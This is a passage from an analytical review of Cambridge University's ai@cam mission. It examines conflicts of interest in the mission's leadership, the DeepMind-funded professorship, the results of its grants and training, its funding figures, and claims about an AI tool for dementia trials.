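People who write a plan and then lead it may have little reason to look for its faults, and ai@cam's leaders also co-write the reports on its progress. The University searched internationally before filling the DeepMind chair, but the record shows no similar competition for the leadership of ai@cam.

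The consultation and the three outside reviewers were the main safeguards at the start. At least two of the reviewers already had connections to Lawrence. Tabitha Goldstaub chaired the AI Council, and Doug Gurr ran Amazon's British business while Lawrence worked for the company. The reviewers were well qualified, but someone with no connection to Lawrence might have been more willing to question whether Cambridge needed the mission. The Steering Group is now the main check. There is no known published criticism of the double role, perhaps only because few people outside Cambridge have looked at it.

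### A chair with other jobs

Lawrence is still a working researcher, so he knows what current AI systems can do, and other academics are more likely to listen to him than to an administrator. He would also keep his post if he handed over the mission, which should make it easier for him to give the University unwelcome advice.

Neither leader can give ai@cam all their time. Lawrence is also a government adviser and an author, and Montgomery also runs Accelerate and other programmes. They have two staff members below them, so one person's illness or departure could delay a good deal of work.

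Since 2025 Lawrence has also had a business interest as co-founder and chief scientist of Trent AI, a London company that sells security for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Spotify leaders back London-based AI agent security startup in $13M* (2026), the company raised $13 million in a round led by LocalGlobe and Cambridge Innovation Capital. Other investors included executives at OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. The work gives Lawrence direct experience of a serious safety problem, but also a financial stake in how companies and governments respond to it while he advises on AI policy.

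There are also links to Cambridge. ai@cam's 2026 report quotes an employee of Cambridge Innovation Capital praising its training for entrepreneurs. RegTech Analyst's *LocalGlobe backs $13m raise for agentic security firm Trent AI* lists "ML@Cam" among the company's early partners, and if that is a University research group, the University should explain the arrangement. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and Lawrence names the company on the web page for his July 2026 talk. But his official ai@cam biography, *Neil Lawrence*, does not mention the company, and adding a sentence about it would be an easy improvement.

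### A professorship paid for by DeepMind

DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company, gave Cambridge nearly £4 million, of which £3.5 million was for the professorship, according to Synced's *Amazon ML Director Begins DeepMind Professorship at Cambridge* (2019). The money helped Cambridge bring a senior researcher back from industry when companies were hiring academics away. When the university announced the post in 2018, it promised the holder "full academic freedom" to pursue research in machine learning. The department ran the search.

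An engineering professor at Duke University told Synced that most donors of chairs like DeepMind's give a lump sum, and the income from it supports the professor. If DeepMind did the same, it cannot punish the professor for an awkward opinion by stopping the payments.

Critics of similar funding worry about subtler effects. *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (Williams, 2019) quotes the Harvard lawyer Yochai Benkler, who wrote that a university "abdicates its central role" when it takes a company's money to study the ethics and politics of that company's business. In the same article, Lina Dencik of Cardiff University warned that universities under pressure to raise outside money become dependent on it. Google replied that it often funds researchers who go on to publish work it disagrees with.

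Clarke, Williams and Swindels (2021) reported in *How Google quietly funds Europe’s leading tech policy institutes* that researchers at such institutes felt no open pressure to go easy on their funders. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, said the money can still influence "the kind of questions you ask yourself". This influence would be very hard to detect, since nobody records the questions researchers decide not to ask.

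Neither investigation criticises the Cambridge chair. Benkler's objection applies less to a post in machine learning than to one in ethics, and would hardly matter if Lawrence did only technical research. But he also leads a mission that advises government on AI, and *The DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, from Queens' College, Cambridge, describes the post as funded for research into AI "and its social applications". Both facts bring the post closer to the cases that worry the critics.

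Lawrence's record is reassuring about his independence from DeepMind. In 2016, before he held the chair, he wrote a Guardian column critical of Google's deal with the National Health Service. *Neil Lawrence*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, lists the column among his articles. Since taking the post he has continued to attack large technology companies, and he dismisses artificial general intelligence, which DeepMind was founded to build.

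The University's wider ties to Google are harder to judge from one professor's independence. Varsity, the student newspaper, reported that Google had become the first funding partner of Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI. In July 2026, ai@cam was developing partnerships with "major technology companies". A company can decline to renew a partnership but cannot take back an endowment, so ai@cam will need rules for partnership money that protect more people than the holder of one chair.

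## Judging whether the mission delivers

Almost all the evidence on ai@cam's results comes from ai@cam itself, mainly from its three annual reports. These are good evidence of what it has done, but weaker evidence of how much difference it made. ai@cam reports that it supported 29 projects in 2025–26: seven long research programmes, eight six-month "sprints", eight experiments in university administration and six projects with local councils.

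### Interdisciplinary research

AI-deas is the main test of the first function. When it opened the scheme, ai@cam (2023) said it wanted to "build coalitions in areas of need". It received 73 proposals, 41 of them from early-career staff. Applicants then merged their ideas into pitches for larger programmes, and five pitches won about £150,000 each, according to ai@cam.

Dividing five by 73 (about 7%) doesn't give a success rate, because 73 is the number of ideas and five is the number of winning teams that later formed around them. If each winning team had absorbed one of the original proposals, five of the 73 would have led to funding, and if each had absorbed ten, 50 would have. ai@cam has not published the number of pitches or the number of applicants who ended up in a winning team, so outsiders can't calculate the odds. At least one merger was large, as the programme on climate and nature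 brought together eight existing Cambridge centres and initiatives. Funding did not increase with the size of the merger, and £75,000 a year pays for roughly one researcher.

The five teams drew on 19 departments. ai@cam later added programmes on education and cultural heritage, and its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) counts 88 researchers from 26 departments across all seven. This is the best evidence for the first function, which is very close to getting people from different departments to share a project. The first grants ran for two years from spring 2024, so it is too early to know how many of these partnerships will continue after the funding ends.

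The scientific results are harder to judge. The heritage team built an online workspace that more than 40 academics and curators have used, and its software has suggested matches for papyrus fragments that researchers had been unable to piece together. An NHS clinic in Cambridge is piloting the fertility team's tool, which predicts the outcome of IVF with 87% accuracy. That figure means little without a baseline, because if 70% of cycles failed, a program that always predicted failure would be 70% accurate.

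### Space for new projects

ai@cam introduced the sprints in 2025 because AI was developing faster. A team that spends two years building on one generation of models may finish with something a newer model can do unaided. Sprints are also much cheaper. ai@cam's *AI-deas Sprint Programme Call 2026* (2026) offers up to £25,000 per team, so one of the original awards would pay for six of them.

Each sprint team has to produce a working prototype, with help from machine-learning engineers. Of the first eight projects, the one on crop disease has probably got furthest. Its forecasts of wheat disease now reach farm advisers in nine countries, although ai@cam does not report how many farmers act on them or whether harvests have improved. Another team worked with the chief scientists of all five of Britain's official nature bodies to test a tool that summarises conservation research.

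ai@cam chose five more teams in October 2026. One will work with Cambridge Women's Aid on a tool that helps domestic-abuse workers trace the digital routes by which an abuser could reach a survivor, according to ai@cam's *From safer workplaces to medieval manuscripts* (2026). Another will use video to detect when forklift drivers are losing concentration, which raises obvious questions about surveillance at work. The team plans to process the video on site and then discard it.

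The short timetable has the same drawback as the short contracts that the 2022 review criticised. The call favours existing teams that know who will use their product, because six months is too short for, say, a historian and an engineer who have just met. ai@cam's plans for the coming year include more sprints but no new two-year programmes, so it may be losing the part of AI-deas that created new teams.

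More than 40 teams of administrative staff applied for support, and eight received it. One of them wanted to use AI to check that students' choices of exam papers complied with the rules, which takes weeks of staff time each year. The team found that it mostly needed an ordinary Python script, and that AI was useful for refining and checking the code. This is one of the more believable results in the 2026 report, because an organisation that only wanted to promote AI would have left it out.

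Other plans under this heading have moved slowly. The 2022 review proposed a physical space for joint work, and in June 2025 ai@cam was still developing "a vision" for one. At the time, it also planned at least five projects with industry and the public sector through its AI Observatory, which it still described as "emerging" a year later.

### Partnerships and the Local Government AI Accelerator

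The clearest example of a partnership is the Local Government AI Accelerator, which pairs Cambridge researchers with councils for 12 months. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government provided £180,000. Six projects at £25,000 each account for £150,000 of that, and ai@cam has not itemised the rest.

In one project, researchers are automating work on the maps that people submit with planning applications. Specialist officers now match each map to real coordinates and trace its outlines, which takes between five minutes and more than an hour. The two councils involved receive tens of thousands of maps a year. The aim is to cut the time per map by at least 75%, according to Government Technology's *University of Cambridge launches Local Government AI Accelerator*. Other teams are using cameras on refuse lorries to spot dumped waste, and analysing nearly ten years of records from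 the London borough of Camden to explain how people fare when they bid for social housing.

Councils chose these problems and can supply much of the data, which removes the main obstacle in the 2022 review's Birmingham example. The map project also has a time target that a council can easily check. But the first cohort is narrower than ai@cam's count of ten partner local authorities suggests. South Cambridgeshire District Council says it is developing five of the six projects.

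ai@cam credits public dialogues with shaping the criteria for these projects. The dialogues took place in November 2025 and May 2026, with more than 120 participants. Applications closed on 13 February 2026, according to ai@cam's *Local Government AI Accelerator*, and ai@cam's *Cambridge launches AI Accelerator to help local government deploy AI* (2026) announced the winners on 29 April, so the May dialogue came too late to affect the choice. The November dialogue could have affected it, but judging how much would require knowing which criteria changed because of it and which proposals failed on those criteria.

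In 2024 ai@cam hoped for something larger, a Citizens' Assembly on AI that would be unique in scale. Neither of the next two annual reports mentions the assembly.

### Training and teaching

The training figures are the largest in ai@cam's reports. The Accelerate Programme had trained over 400 researchers by March 2024, more than 1,500 by June 2025 and over 2,000 by July 2026, and its most popular workshops have waiting lists. ai@cam can take only part of the credit, because Accelerate is older than ai@cam and had about £7 million of its own funding from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation. Interest in language models also surged over the same period, which would have filled courses at any university.

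Attendance does not show whether people use what they learned. The best evidence that some do is the single case of Jacob Forward, a history PhD student who joined a study group on language models and a year later was teaching several of the methods to others in the field. A survey of former participants could show how common this is.

ai@cam did not fund a group of undergraduate teaching projects until October 2026, more than three years after its first workshop on the subject. The six projects are in architecture, economics, genomic medicine, law, physics and psychology. ai@cam's *AI for Teaching and Learning* (2026) offers up to £10,000 for each six-month project, and the teams will present their findings in May or June 2027.

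ai@cam's *Six Cambridge projects to explore how AI is changing teaching and learning* (2026) describes at least two projects that appear to be proper experiments. Architecture students will complete similar design tasks with and without AI, and independent experts will rate the originality of the work. In psychology, some students will use an AI coach that questions them about scientific papers, while others do equivalent exercises without it. The law project will give students plausible but unreliable AI-generated research and ask them to check it against the original authorities. These studies are small, but they could produce firmer evidence than the much bigger training programme has.

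### The Policy Lab and national priorities

By June 2025 the Policy Lab had published five policy briefs and consulted nine government departments. Since then it has focused mainly on "sovereign AI", a country's ability to build and run AI without depending too heavily on foreign suppliers. In July 2025 it brought together over 50 people from more than 30 organisations to help the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology think through its strategy. The resulting brief argued that Britain was leaving itself dependent on others because its policies on innovation, industry, competition and procurement did not fit together. ai@cam staff presented the findings to the department's AI team in January 2026.

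So officials listened, which is most of what a policy lab can arrange, but it is much harder to show that they did anything differently. ai@cam lists "policy frameworks adopted by government" among its results for 2025–26 but does not name one. Government has paid for some of the work, which is a better sign that it values it. The AI-deas team on cities won over £200,000 through the UK's AI Security Institute to write guidance on AI for local authorities.

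### How to read the money figures

ai@cam's reports mix three kinds of figure. Grants that ai@cam makes are spending, outside money that its projects win is income, and bids are requests that may come to nothing.

| Year | Grants made | Outside money won | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £750,000 to five AI-deas teams | Over £190,000 | Over £100 million, pending or in development |
| 2024–25 | No total published | Over £300,000 | Over £9 million in progress |
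| 2025–26 | No total published; £150,000 to six council projects | Over £300,000 by AI-deas teams; £180,000 for the Accelerator | Over £150 million |

It is unclear whether the amounts won cover single years or everything up to that point, so they should not be added together.

The bids fell from £100 million to £9 million and then rose to £150 million, mostly because ai@cam counted different things. The £9 million was research grant applications from AI-deas teams. The £150 million includes over £50 million in research bids that ai@cam contributed to, often alongside other parts of the University, and over £100 million in proposals to philanthropists. Only the £300,000 has been received, and it can't be divided by the £150 million to get a success rate because the two figures concern different applications. It is a modest return on the £750,000 given to the first five teams alone, though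 large research grants often take years to win. ai@cam has not reported what happened to the £9 million of applications.

ai@cam has still not published its total budget. It says that around 70% of its expenditure goes directly to research and innovation, which would leave about 30% for running the programme. That split is plausible, but the total could be £500,000 or £5 million. It is also unclear whether "research and innovation" covers only grants or also engineers, training and events. The central cost may be low partly because other budgets pay for things ai@cam uses, such as Accelerate's courses.

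Seven programmes at £150,000 each over two years cost £525,000 a year, eight sprints at £25,000 each cost £200,000, and the council projects cost £150,000. If that £875,000 is the 70%, ai@cam spends roughly £1.25 million a year. This estimate assumes that the two later programmes and the first sprints received the same amounts as the others, and it leaves out the administration projects, so it could be wrong by several hundred thousand pounds. ai@cam could resolve the uncertainty by publishing its annual spending in its next report.

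### Testing one claim: predicting dementia

The most striking claims in the 2026 report are about the brain health team led by Zoe Kourtzi, a professor of psychology. According to ai@cam, the team's tools for detecting dementia early are three times more sensitive than standard care and cut the number of patients needed for an Alzheimer's trial by 90%.

The main paper behind the second claim is *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*. Kourtzi's team reanalysed data from AMARANTH, a trial of lanabecestat, a drug that reduces the build-up of the protein beta-amyloid in the brain. The trial enrolled about 2,200 patients with early Alzheimer's disease, according to *Turning failure into success*, and stopped early because the drug did not slow their decline. The team used a model to sort the patients by how fast their disease was likely to progress. Among slow progressors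 at an earlier stage, cognitive decline was 46% slower with the drug, while fast progressors showed no significant benefit.

The model used only data from the start of the trial, so the team could not sort patients by their outcomes. But the team divided them after the trial had failed, and if researchers split a failed trial's patients in enough ways, some group will appear to benefit by chance. Differences between patients are also only one possible reason such trials fail. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* lists others, including that the drugs removed too little amyloid or that amyloid is a poor marker of the disease. Testing whether the benefit is real requires a new trial that uses the model to select patients in advance. Until then, ai@cam's 2025 statement that the tool "rescued a failed clinical trial" is too strong.

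The paper's abstract reports a smaller sample size but does not give the 90% figure. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to (σ/δ)², where δ is the effect of the drug and σ is the variation between patients. Cutting that number by 90% requires δ/σ to be about 3.2 times as large, since 3.2² is roughly 10. That could happen if the drug works well in one group and not at all in the rest. Even then, researchers would have to screen many more people to find patients in that group, so the cost of the trial would fall by less than 90%.

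"Three times more sensitive" needs more explanation, because ai@cam does not specify which test it used for comparison, or in which patients. Sensitivity normally means the share of true cases that a test detects. Since that share cannot exceed 100%, a test can be three times as sensitive as standard care only if standard care detects no more than a third of cases.

It is also unclear how much of this work ai@cam paid for. It gave the team about £150,000 in 2024 but has not published its share of the total. AMARANTH had ended in 2018, so others had already paid for the most expensive part of the evidence. The team also reported results within about a year of starting its AI-deas project, which suggests it had developed at least some of the method beforehand. ai@cam may have helped more with later work, including a spin-out company, Prodromic, and pilot programmes using NHS data.

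### Would it have happened anyway?

Kourtzi said the team's Brain Health Hub "would not be possible without the support and funding from ai ...". According to the 2026 report, researchers across the programmes consistently say similar things.

The funded researchers know their own projects best, and money for interdisciplinary work is hard to find. But people rarely tell a funder that they could have managed without it, especially if they may apply again. ai@cam also chose which statements to print, and applicants for the 2026 sprints had to agree to help with its publicity. Most importantly, there is no comparison group. ai@cam picked promising researchers at a very rich university, and some of them would have found other money.

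ai@cam could make a fair comparison without much difficulty, because it knows who applied in 2023 and which sprint teams narrowly missed selection in 2026. It could count how many of the unsuccessful applicants later worked with another department, won a grant or built their prototype anyway, and compare them with the winners. None of its annual reports cites an independent evaluation. Outside coverage is little help, because articles such as Government Technology's mostly repeat the announcement.

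### Endowed chairs and a Cambridge AI Lab

ai@cam believes it has outgrown small grants. In the 2026 report, it describes the gap between what it has shown it can do and the money for the next stage as its "central challenge". It wants endowed professorships, postdoctoral posts that last longer than a single project, and steady support for schemes such as the Accelerator, which now depend on funding from year to year.

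One possible source is the government. In early 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, invited universities to compete for a single lab for fundamental AI research, worth up to £40 million. Each could lead only one bid, according to UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*. *Coordinated call*, a notice to staff from C2D3, Cambridge's centre for data-driven research, said that ai@cam would coordinate the University's application. ai@cam later wrote that it had assembled a proposal from five departments within four weeks for a major UKRI call, which it did not name. Neither the notice nor ai@cam's account establishes that Cambridge submitted a bid to lead the lab.

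On 23 June 2026 ministers announced two labs instead of one, led by Oxford and University College London (UCL). The labs will share up to £60 million over six years, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. Cambridge is a partner in the UCL lab, which will develop new designs for open-source AI. UKRI is giving each lab about £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment it scheduled for autumn 2026. The awards are weak evidence of the quality of ai@cam's own work, because UKRI wanted new kinds of AI model and ai@cam mostly funds uses of existing ones. But two of Cambridge's closest rivals now lead the sort of large, long-term programme that ai@cam wants.

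The other source is private donors. ai@cam is working with the University's fundraising office on a proposed Cambridge AI Lab, but has not published a plan or a price. A University web page invites gifts to ai@cam without giving a target. ai@cam was already preparing a case for "transformational funding" in 2024.

A great advantage of endowed chairs is that the income continues after a grant would have ended, so a professor can spend ten years on a difficult problem and train a succession of students. DeepMind gave £3.5 million for Lawrence's post, so ten chairs at that price would cost £35 million.

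But professors with academic freedom can drop the mission's priorities as soon as they arrive, whereas ai@cam can choose new problems for every round of sprints. New chairs would also do little for the careers of junior researchers who work between disciplines. The evidence ai@cam has gathered so far concerns small grants, quick projects and introductions, so even if all of those worked, a donor would have learned very little about whether Cambridge needs a £100 million lab.
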